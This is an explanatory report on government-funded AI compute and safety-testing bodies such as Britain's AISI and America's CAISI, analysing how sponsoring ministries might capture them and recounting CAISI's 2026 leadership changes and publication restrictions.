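# Public funding of AI compute and safety evaluation, and the risk of capture by sponsoring ministries

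## What are these public bodies, and what would capture by a ministry mean?

Since 2023 a growing number of governments have paid for computing power and safety testing, both of which outside scrutiny of advanced artificial intelligence depends on. Computing power, or "compute", means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train, run and test large AI models. Public bodies divide time on these machines among researchers and government users. Governments also employ scientists to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The best-known testing teams are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became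 CAISI in June 2025 and changed its name again in 2026.

Most of this money passes through a government department, the sponsoring ministry, which funds the body, answers for it in the legislature and usually appoints its head. The ministry tends to have other responsibilities too, such as growing the national AI industry and managing relations with foreign governments. A test result or a refused application for compute can cause difficulties for any of these, and the people it embarrasses may also decide the body's budget for the next year.

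### Why governments pay

Cost is the clearest reason for public compute. Frontier models run on thousands of expensive chips, and university groups that cannot afford them have to work on small models or ask a company for access. In AISI's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Government named Isambard-AI as its national AI Research Resource and expected it to be among the most powerful supercomputers in Europe built for AI. Expertise is also scarce. In *AI Safety Institutes*, Variengien and Martinet (2024) noted that public testers compete with very well-funded companies for engineers, and that AISI had opened an office in San Francisco to be near the people it hoped to hire.

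The case for public testing rests more on distrust. According to the UK Government, developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that states guard closely. To judge whether a model would really help someone make a weapon, the tester has to know which steps are difficult. Finally, a public tester has no product to sell. The founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", which meant independence from companies.

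In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) gave the fullest early account of why it might help to put such a team inside government. They found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were small, technical teams that focused on safety and had no regulatory powers. They argued that government status had probably made it easier to negotiate access to unreleased models, because a company that refused a voluntary test risked tougher rules later. It may also have given the institutes access to sensitive information from other agencies. And it tied their agendas more closely to the public interest, which may have made capture by private groups less likely than at an industry-run body.

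These claims are rightly hedged, since the institutes were less than a year old and only the British one had published substantial work on evaluations. If companies cooperate on access because they fear regulation, the tester's bargaining power depends on ministers being willing to regulate. Araujo and colleagues went on to discuss three challenges for the institutes: too narrow a focus, overlap with existing organisations, and closeness to industry. They did not include pressure from the host department. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison from the same year, addressed the problem more directly. It listed elections among the main influences on an institute's resources, and contrasted AISI, which had £100 million and a commitment to maintain its yearly funding until 2030, with the American institute, whose $10 million for 2024/25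 Congress would have to renew each year.

### Legal forms, by distance from ministers

The table lists the main ways governments set up publicly funded bodies, in order of formal distance from the minister, with examples from inside and outside AI.

| Legal form | Who directs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry | The minister, through the ordinary civil-service chain | AISI, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
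| Executive agency, in the British sense: legally part of a ministry, with its own management | A chief executive runs daily work; the minister sets aims and budget | Britain's medicines regulator |
| Arm's-length body with its own board | The board; the minister usually appoints its members and sets the grant | UK Research and Innovation, the research funder |
| Body answering to the legislature | A head who reports to legislators instead of ministers | The US Government Accountability Office |
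| Non-profit or consortium on public grants | Its own trustees or members; the ministry acts through the terms and renewal of the grant | A group of universities that runs a supercomputer |

Real institutions do not always fit these categories. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency with its own director, which is part of the Department of Commerce. It is therefore closest to the executive agency, with one layer of management between the testers and the politician. Japan's institute also had a host agency under the economy ministry when Araujo and colleagues described it.

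The order in the table is also a poor guide to who controls the funding. No minister can give orders to a university consortium, but a consortium whose only grant runs out in twelve months may have more to fear from displeasing an official than a civil servant with a permanent post does. Distance from government can also be a disadvantage. An outside non-profit has a weaker claim to classified material and cannot hint to a company that regulation will follow a refusal, so two of the advantages in the 2024 argument are weaker for bodies further from the centre of government.

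### Independence on paper and in practice

Researchers who study regulation deal with this gap by distinguishing formal from actual independence. Formal independence is the protection that a law or founding document gives, such as fixed terms of office, budget rules and limits on what a minister may order. Actual independence, which the literature often calls "de facto" independence, is the extent to which the body in practice decides and publishes without political interference.

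*The independence of regulatory authorities* traces the formal idea of independence to research on central banks, which divided it into two kinds. A bank has political independence if it can choose its objectives without government influence, and economic independence if it can use its instruments, such as interest rates, without restriction. Researchers then scored banks mostly on their statutes, including how board members are appointed and whether monetary decisions need approval. The two kinds of independence apply fairly well to AI testing. A ministry might reasonably tell an institute to study cyber risks, which limits its choice of objectives, but still leave it free to choose the tests, run them and report the results.

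Scores of this kind are based on documents, and an agency can be more or less independent in practice than its score indicates. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, looked for organisational, institutional and political reasons why agencies depart from their formal status. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) even says that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one that is formally separate. The OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists finance, leadership, staff behaviour and the political cycle among the many ways pressure can reach a regulator. Its evidence came from a survey of 48 regulators, which included both formally independent regulators and regulators inside ministries, according to Risk & Regulation's *Are regulators the new men in black*. How much formal protection helps is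 an empirical question, and the experience of other expert bodies is more relevant to it than any definition.

The OECD also treats independence as a means to a better public service. This seems right for AI bodies. A testing institute that answered to nobody could waste public money or pursue its staff's own theories of risk. Its users need confidence that a result would have been the same whoever was in office.

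### What capture means

The term "capture" comes from the study of how industries influence the agencies that regulate them. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a state can tax and coerce, which a company cannot, and that an industry with enough political influence will try to use those powers to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

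In one of his examples, Stigler examined the limits that every American state had placed on the size and weight of trucks by the early 1930s. He found tighter limits where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks took the most business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The article has become the standard reference for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler did not use that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

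Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that Stigler too easily inferred what lawmakers intended from who gained. Every policy moves income around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only what one interested observer expected.

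Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly. It occurs when an industry consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest, and show that the interest acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of that shift. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they prefer that error to the more common one of seeing capture where there is none.

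They also treat capture as a matter of degree. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's closing chapter in the same book, distinguishes weak capture from strong. Suppose a regulation brings benefits B at a cost K, and capture destroys value C. Capture is weak if B − K − C stays above the minimum net benefit that makes the policy worth having, so a weakly captured agency is worse than it should be but still better than none. Capture is strong if B − K − C falls below that minimum.

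The arithmetic fits public compute quite well. If politics steers a tenth of the machine time to undeserving projects, the rest still does some good. It fits testing less well, because a test is useful only to the extent that people believe it. One suppressed report, once discovered, casts doubt on all the others, so a small amount of interference could destroy much of the value of testing.

### Ministers in place of industry

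Carpenter and Moss wrote with companies in mind, though they allow that another interest, such as a labour union, could take industry's place in the definition. An AI body would be captured if, at the expense of its stated public purpose, it served the firms it tests or supplies (industry capture) or the ministers or officials above it (ministerial capture).

Including ministers in the definition is a bigger step than including unions, because a union has no right to run a regulator, while a minister in an elected government has a lawful claim to direct public bodies and often a duty to. Similarly, Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when it comes through mechanisms that voters have sanctioned than when an agency starts it alone. Voters may want less testing of AI, or more compute for industry and less for universities. If a government promises such a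 policy and carries it out openly, that is not capture, even if the policy is unwise.

Governments can also take back powers they have given away. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (2022) describes how European politicians came into sharp conflict with independent regulators they had created, sometimes publicly questioned the original grant of powers, and in some cases reversed or revised it. An open change like this leaves a record, and opponents can fight it, but a phone call to the head of an agency about one pending report leaves no record. It is therefore important to separate general direction, an instruction on overall aims, from case direction, an instruction on a single loan, allocation, test or report. A minister who tells a testing institute to put cyber risks first, and publishes the letter, is giving general direction. A minister who asks it to hold back its findings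 on a particular company's model until a trade visit is over is giving case direction, which is where suspicion of capture should begin. Only a quarter of the regulators that the OECD studied received written general direction in the form of a government statement of what it expected of them.

Ministerial and industry capture can also overlap. A ministry responsible for the growth of the AI sector may pass on a company's complaint as its own policy, so that the minister's office applies pressure on the firm's behalf. A minister may also put pressure on testers in ways that companies dislike, for example to make a domestic product look more dangerous than it is because its maker has fallen out with the government.

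### How capture would look in each kind of body

Computing time is scarce, so capture of a body that allocates it would look like favouritism, with time going to a friendly company, a marginal constituency or a project that the minister wants to announce. Stigler's analysis suggests why this might be attractive. He thought that industries usually prefer control over entry to cash subsidies, because newcomers keep arriving to share the cash unless some acceptable device limits who can receive it. A selection panel for a supercomputer is such a device. But this favouritism leaves evidence, because the losers know that they lost, and outsiders can compare the awards with the reviewers' scores if the body publishes both.

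Capture of a testing body might mean that a test is never run, that a worrying paragraph is cut from a summary, or that a report appears after the decision it should have informed. This can happen without anyone obviously losing out, and a developer is unlikely to complain that an unflattering report was never published. There are also legitimate reasons to withhold results, such as keeping instructions for a weapon out of print, and the UK Government committed AISI to share results only where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". But a reader outside government cannot tell whether a result was withheld for security or for convenience.

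This matters more because the testers have few other powers. AISI's founding paper said that the institute would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Such a body's influence comes from what it tells companies, officials and the public, so a ministry could capture it largely by controlling what it says.

### A test for ministerial capture

Four questions turn these definitions into something that one can apply to a particular decision or change at a public body.

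1. Who wanted the change? The answer should name a minister, an official or an adviser, and rest on evidence that the person sought the change, beyond the fact that he or she gained from it.
2. By what means did they get it? A published instruction, a budget cut, a dismissal and a private request are different things, and it matters whether the direction was general or concerned a single case.
3. Against which stated purpose did it run? The standard is the statute or founding document in force at the time.
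4. What effect did it have on output? For compute this means who got how much machine time. For testing it means which tests the body ran and what it published, and when.

Two cases from American regulation show how these questions apply. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers attributed this to the quiet influence of existing stations. Moss and Carpenter recount that a re-examination found no sign of improper pressure from the stations, and that every major group, including listeners, had supported the refusal. The allegation of capture therefore fails on the first question. After the Gulf of Mexico spill of 2010, many people believed that the oil industry had captured the Minerals Management Service. That allegation is harder to support on the third question, because legislators had given the agency aims that may not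 have been compatible, so a decision that went against one aim could have served another.

AI bodies may well have the same trouble. The UK Government wanted AISI to protect the public from surprises, but also expected its work to help AI become more widely adopted. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one way to identify the public interest is to look at statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. If a body's purpose is set out only in a policy paper, as AISI's was, the ministry that wrote that purpose can also rewrite it. Any change of purpose then needs to be examined as a separate decision, by asking who requested it, whether they did so openly, and what the body stopped doing afterwards.

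The fourth question is hard but may be answerable. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on American mine safety, which found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement beyond the influence of industry. Researchers can therefore detect a political effect separately from a commercial one. A political effect does not by itself show capture, since voters may have chosen new leaders to enforce the law differently.

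Evidence on all four questions, over repeated decisions, would amount to capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. A single proven episode is interference, which may be serious enough. If a minister applies pressure and the body publishes anyway, the body has withstood it. Staff who have watched a colleague lose a post may also learn to drop tests that would annoy the minister, without anyone telling them to and without leaving a record in the files. Carpenter and Moss would treat capture as not shown in that case unless there was proof that someone set out to produce this result. Yet for a body that produces only information, this could be the most common way to lose independence.

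## By what means can a ministry bend a body that it funds?

A ministry can put pressure on a body through its head, budget, remit, publications, access to secrets and models, staff and organisational structure. These channels leave different kinds of evidence for anyone investigating a suspected case. A new remit is usually a dated public document, while a delayed report may leave only a few internal emails.

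Blocking one channel of ministry influence is rarely enough. An AI testing institute with guaranteed funding is still exposed if the minister can dismiss its head at will. NASA has a separate team check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) explains that NASA also gives that team separate managers and budget because one kind of independence would not be enough.

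### The head and the budget

A minister who appoints a like-minded head may never need to give an instruction. The appointment is public, and the new head's career is usually easy to look up, but neither proves that the minister wanted particular results. Patterns across many appointments are better evidence. *The politicization of regulatory agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined about 700 top-level appointments to more than 100 regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. It found that people with ties to a governing party were much more likely to be appointed as an agency's formal independence increased. Politicians seem to use appointments to make up for the control they have formally given away, according to scilog's *Between party politics and independence*, a summary of the research from the Austrian Science Fund.

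Ennser-Jedenastik also found that formal independence protected sitting heads with opposition ties from losing their posts early. A fixed term may therefore protect the current head while making the choice of the next one more political. It is unclear how far this applies to a small technical institute with few qualified candidates for head and no regulatory powers worth capturing.

A dismissal leaves better evidence of interference than an appointment does, because outsiders can compare its date with the reports the body was preparing at the time. But a minister can also remove someone without a dismissal, by letting a contract expire or by asking for a resignation that both sides attribute to personal reasons.

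Yearly budgets let a ministry apply pressure without mentioning any report. An institute head who has to request next year's money in the autumn will have that request in mind when deciding what to publish in the summer. Budget figures are usually public, but cuts have many innocent causes. It helps to check whether similar bodies under the same ministry lost as much, and whether the cut fell on the team that had produced the unwelcome work.

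Short-term funding also weakens a tester, even when nobody intends it to. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African projects that evaluated AI systems or the methods for testing them. All twelve depended on time-limited resources such as research grants and free credits from cloud companies. The paper concluded that such funding can produce good individual evaluations but does not pay for a permanent team that can retest models as they change. Private money is not an easy alternative, because philanthropic funders can withdraw faster than elections change governments, and foundations with close government ties may attach conditions of their own (*Signals in the Noise*, 2026).

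### What the body may study, publish and see

A ministry that does not want findings on a subject can remove it from the body's remit. Ministers are normally entitled to give this kind of general direction, and if the ministry publishes the new remit, the change is easier to trace than influence through any other channel. AISI has no statute to protect its remit, and bias and discrimination were dropped from its scope when it changed its name (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A ministry can have a similar effect by adding duties without adding staff, so that the body never gets to the unwelcome subject. Detecting this requires comparing the body's projects before and after the change.

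Control over publication is more direct. The ministry may have a right to approve reports, see them early, choose their release date or write the summary that most people read. Officials can legitimately use early access to correct errors and spot sensitive details, but it also gives them time to object. A complete halt to publication is hard to hide. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that American officials told CAISI in 2026 to stop issuing public reports. Delays and edits are much easier to hide, because the published report looks like any other. Proving them requires earlier drafts and correspondence, which outsiders may not be able to get. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents on the framework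 even after an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

A body can also lose independence if it lacks access to the models and secret information its tests require. A ministry or security agency can delay clearances, leave the body out of briefings, or advise companies to take their models elsewhere.

Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which means deciding what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. In their African cases, evaluators who had only design authority never achieved more than partial independence, while the two projects with high independence had both kinds of authority. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that their definitions partly create this link, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They were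 concerned with developers and foreign partner institutions, but a ministry that controls the clearances or pays for the computing is in a similar position.

Loss of access may leave no public trace. Security agencies seldom announce that they have refused a clearance. Rost points out that nobody has to inform Parliament or the public when a company declines to give AISI a model before release.

### Staff and structure

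Ministries often lend staff to the bodies they fund. These secondments can bring in expertise that a young institute lacks, especially on security. But the ministry usually decides the official's next promotion, and the official can tell it about an awkward result well before the institute's head does. Staff lists and organisation charts can show who is on loan, but few bodies publish them in enough detail.

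Research on staffing inside ministries suggests that party loyalty plays a part in such moves. Ennser-Jedenastik's *Vom Ministerkabinett in die Sektionsleitung* found that, among Austrian civil servants who had worked in ministers' private offices and later became heads of department, the vast majority were appointed by ministers of the same party. Only a minority were appointed by the minister they had served. These were permanent jobs within ministries, so the study is little evidence of how seconded staff behave in a testing institute.

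Finally, a government can merge a body with another, move it to a different department or rename it. A merger can end the head's contract and cancel commitments made under the old structure. The change is public, but the official explanation is nearly always efficiency or new priorities, and often it is true.

Repeated reorganisation may have effects that no minister planned. *Legacies of the past* (Kleizen, 2019) found that staff in public organisations with long histories of structural reform saw more risk in speaking up on controversial issues, which Kleizen calls "defensive silence". They also paid more attention to political signals and felt that their organisation had less autonomy. This is evidence about perceptions, and political trouble may make a body both more cautious and more likely to face reform. Still, it seems quite plausible that staff who have been through several restructurings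 will consider the risk of another when they write a report.

### Self-censorship and the decision to publish

Staff may hold back results without being told to, because they expect trouble. One reason is that somebody has to judge their work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that when firms assess employees subjectively, employees have an incentive to agree with their supervisor's opinion. Rewarding good performance creates this incentive, so a firm that wants honest advice may do better to avoid performance pay. This analysis fits AI testing well because it is hard to measure whether a warning about a model was correct, particularly if the developer acts on it and nothing happens. The ministry's judgment of the testing body's head is therefore bound to be partly subjective.

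A simple condition describes the head's decision. Let V be the value that the head places on publishing a report, p the chance of punishment for it and L the loss that punishment would bring. The head publishes if

V > p × L.

Suppose V is 10 and L is 40 on the scale the head uses to weigh conscience against career. The head then publishes only if the chance of punishment, p, is below 25%. Most of the channels described above work by raising p or L. By contrast, a fixed term lowers p, a multi-year budget lowers L, and a strong professional norm of openness raises V. The decision depends on the head's own estimate of p, so a dismissal at a neighbouring agency can change what the head publishes.

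The condition simplifies a model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025). There, each person wants to express a certain amount of dissent, and the authority chooses how much to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. People differ in boldness, meaning how much they value speaking their mind relative to avoiding punishment. If every offence carries the same penalty, a person speaks freely when their boldness, multiplied by the gap between the dissent they want to express and the amount the authority tolerates, exceeds the expected punishment.

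Daymude and colleagues prove that, for any population, some policy silences everyone. Under this policy, the authority tolerates no dissent, sees everything and threatens a sufficiently severe and believable punishment. Since everyone complies, it never has to punish anyone. An authority can't easily see all private conversation, but a ministry can read any report that an institute publishes. A testing institute that has had no dismissals or budget cuts could therefore be completely free or completely intimidated.

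If the authority in the model often misses mild criticism and punishes in proportion to the offence, some people tone down their criticism instead of dropping it. In a testing institute, this might mean moving a worrying result from the summary to an appendix.

The model also suggests that an authority that starts out moderate and adjusts its policy step by step may never become severe if enough people resist at the beginning and accept punishment, because punishing them is a burden on the authority. This is less encouraging for a testing institute, because a minister may need to discipline only one person there, while the simulations had 100,000 people.

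Investigators have little evidence to work with here. They can look for planned tests that staff dropped without a technical reason, or for differences between what researchers publish at the institute and what they say after leaving. Financial conflicts of interest are easier to manage, through disclosure and withdrawal from the case. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that political conflicts are harder to identify and contain, and calls for more research on the problem.

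### Why a sincere founder may later want control

A minister can found an independent body in good faith and later regret it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the classic explanation, which economists call time inconsistency. They argued that a government that makes the best decision it can in each period, given what has already happened, usually does worse overall than if it had committed to a rule, because people's earlier decisions depend on what they expect the government to do later.

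One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. If people were sure the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be sensible, so they build and the government pays for the levees. Patents are another example. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely, yet a government known to do this would discourage future inventors.

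Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when a policymaker takes the whole future into account. The policymaker still has no reason to count how expectations of today's choice affected decisions people have already made. The problem also doesn't depend on bad motives or conflicting interests. As Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, it arises even in a society where all households are identical.

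When a minister sets up a testing institute, companies have to decide whether to share unreleased models, scientists whether to leave better-paid jobs, and everyone else whether to believe the results. They are more likely to cooperate if they expect the institute to publish what it finds. A promise of independence therefore makes the institute more credible at the start, when the minister has to give up almost nothing to keep it. The promise becomes harder to keep when the institute has its first unwelcome finding, but by then the companies have handed over their models and the scientists have changed jobs, and the minister can take their cooperation for granted.

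Suppose, using invented numbers, that the institute's credibility is worth 10 to the minister and that publishing an unwelcome report would reduce that by 4. The minister would end up with 6 by publishing the report and 10 by secretly suppressing it. But if people had foreseen the suppression, the institute would have had no credibility and the minister would have gained nothing. When the institute is founded, the minister would therefore gladly accept a binding promise to publish, which is worth 6, but would prefer to be free of it when the report arrives.

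A minister who expects to stay in office, and expects any suppression to be discovered, has a reason to keep the promise anyway, because suppressing a finding now would damage the minister's credibility later. That reason is weaker when ministerial careers are short, when suppression is hard to detect, or when the government's political stake in AI is growing. Discussing AI in policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that evaluators need independence from parts of government that have "staked political capital on the productivity case". The more a government has promised from AI, the more an adverse finding hurts it politically. A government may be similarly tempted to interfere with a state bank that it founded to lend on merit when an election approaches.

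A ministry may have legitimate reasons to want control. In *Credibility vs. Control*, Ennser-Jedenastik describes a conflict between party government, which requires politicians to have firm control over policy, and credible regulation, which requires them to give some of it up. Voters will blame the minister for a mishandled AI scare whether or not the minister had any say in it. In the earlier cases of European regulators that lost powers, conflict was particularly likely when problems arose in sensitive fields such as energy and communications, according to *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*.

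### What suppression does to readers

Suppression can destroy a lot of information. Suppose the institute tests 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous. Its tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. It issues an adverse report on each flagged model and says nothing about the rest.

The tests therefore flag 180 of the 200 dangerous models and miss 20. They also flag 40 of the 800 safe models and clear 760. If the institute publishes everything, 780 models have no adverse report, and 20 of these, or 2.6%, are dangerous. If the ministry instead suppresses half of the 220 adverse reports at random, the group without a report gains 90 dangerous and 20 safe models, so 110 of 890, or 12.4%, are dangerous. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of suppression.

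| Adverse reports suppressed | Dangerous models without a report | Safe models without a report | Chance that a model without a report is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 760 | 20 ÷ 780 = 2.6% |
| Half | 20 + 90 = 110 | 760 + 20 = 780 | 110 ÷ 890 = 12.4% |
| 80% | 20 + 144 = 164 | 760 + 32 = 792 | 164 ÷ 956 = 17.2% |
| All | 20 + 180 = 200 | 760 + 40 = 800 | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |

Full suppression returns readers to the 20% they believed before any test. Suppressing even one report in ten raises the figure from 2.6% to 4.7%. Readers who do not know about the suppression will trust models they should not. Readers who suspect it will doubt every model without a report, including the safe ones, so suppression also harms honest developers.

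Cutting the budget can have the same effect. If the institute can afford to test only half of the models, chosen at random, and does not say which ones it tested, a model without an adverse report is again dangerous with probability 12.4%. A published list of completed tests would help with both problems, because readers could see which models the institute had tested and ask for the missing reports.

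*State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015) analyses a related problem, in which a ruler decides whether to stop the media from reporting bad news that could cause a revolt. Citizens know that the ruler has a reason to hide bad news, so they become more suspicious when they hear nothing. The ruler suppresses a report only if publishing it would make a revolt more likely than silence would, by a margin that exceeds the cost of suppression.

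Two of Shadmehr and Bernhardt's results seem relevant to AI testing. When the media are good at finding news, silence looks worse to citizens, and the ruler suppresses only very bad news. By analogy, a ministry above a capable institute might interfere rarely, but in the cases that matter most. They also find that the ruler would gain from committing to suppress slightly less, because citizens would then think better of silence. Without that commitment, the ruler considers each report separately and ignores this benefit. This is much the same problem that Kydland and Prescott described, and it gives even a self-interested minister a reason to accept some limits in advance. However, an elected minister does not face revolt and has to deal with legislators and courts, which the model leaves out.

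### Justified secrecy and exaggerated danger

The calculation treats all suppression as harmful and random, but some of it may be neither. Suppose officials reviewing the 220 adverse reports stopped only the 40 about safe models. The chance that a model without a report was dangerous would fall slightly, to 20 out of 820, or 2.4%, and every published report would be correct. A ministry that says it stopped only mistaken reports could be telling the truth, but readers cannot check this without seeing the reports it stopped.

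Secrecy can also be right when a report is accurate, as with instructions for a weapon, and American law has long accepted such reasons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recounts that the Atomic Energy Act classifies information on nuclear weapon design by default, and that the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that affect national security. In many cases an institute could state that a model failed a test and withhold the method. That would preserve most of what the table measures, though sometimes an attacker will learn where to look just from knowing that the model failed.

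The publishing condition also has a gap, because V may be high for bad reasons. A testing institute gets attention, and perhaps a larger budget, when it finds danger. If it lowered its standards so that it flagged 20% of safe models instead of 5%, it would issue 340 adverse reports instead of 220, and the share concerning dangerous models would fall from 82% to 53%. A minister who questioned such reports might be protecting the public from a self-serving institute. Honest testers could also disagree about where to set the threshold, because test results are often grounds for further investigation rather than proof. Having a second team repeat the test would help to distinguish exaggeration by the institute from interference by the ministry, if that team had access to the same model and did not depend on the same ministry for money.

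## What happened to the American testing centre?

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. Officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings, and by November they had reportedly asked some of its staff to answer informally to the White House. Agency web pages, letters from members of Congress and the centre's own reports establish much of this sequence. Accounts of who gave the orders, and why, come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the government disputes some of these accounts.

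### Founding and new mission

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*). It was then called the AI Safety Institute and was part of NIST. Companies cooperated with it voluntarily. The leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic became partners in 2024, and the institute tested unreleased models jointly with its British counterpart. In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, Fortune (2025) reported fears of staff cuts at the institute. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, told the magazine that the savings would be trivial.

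In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new purpose. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. In a set of slides titled *NIST Announcements*, NIST's acting director described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI and confirmed that it would stay within the agency (Burkhardt, 2025).

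The minister announced this change openly and on the president's authority, so it counts as general direction. It also affected the testing less than many people expected. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the centre was expected to switch from safety to speeding AI up, but it kept evaluating models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre more work. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's latest name, counts seventeen tasks from that plan. One was to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results.

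Over the following year the centre published evaluations of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI was also testing American models, but in early June 2026 NIST's list of the centre's news showed no comparable report devoted to an American model since the name change.

### The removal of Collin Burns

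In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as head of CAISI four days into his tenure, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. The article reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared it a supply-chain risk.

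Commerce gave a different account to Mitchell, who writes for the Daily Signal. According to that account, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose someone else. A Commerce official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A note under Mitchell's article says an earlier version described Burns as leaving CAISI.

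The two accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job, and Commerce gave no reason for preferring Fall to him. Burns's past at Anthropic is a plausible explanation, but the administration was not uniformly hostile to the company. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time, and by early May Commerce had renegotiated the company's testing agreement. Under either account, the head of CAISI had no effective protection against sudden removal.

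### The testing agreements and the fight over who should test

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. NIST said at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The public had seen only a handful of these evaluations.

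Six days later the announcement was gone. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led to an error message and, later, to CAISI's own site. Transformer says Commerce gave no explanation. The redirect could be routine website tidying, although NIST's list of the centre's news also had no entry for the agreements in early June. The cooperation seems to have continued, because at the end of September CAISI's careers page still described leading companies as voluntary partners in testing before release.

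The announcement disappeared during a dispute over which part of government should test AI. Citing two anonymous sources, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the Washington Post that the administration was sharply split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). According to Lawfare, Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had proposed a testing centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*.

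### Executive Order 14409 and the instruction to stop publishing

Trump settled part of the dispute on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order put the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a "classified benchmarking process" to measure what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The three would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

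Companies could choose to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing or approval.

Commerce was not among the three agencies in charge of the classified tests. In principle this left room for CAISI, whose stated mission is to lead unclassified evaluations. The agencies that gained the work were not all in better shape. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes CISA as "in tatters", with a third of its staff gone and no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

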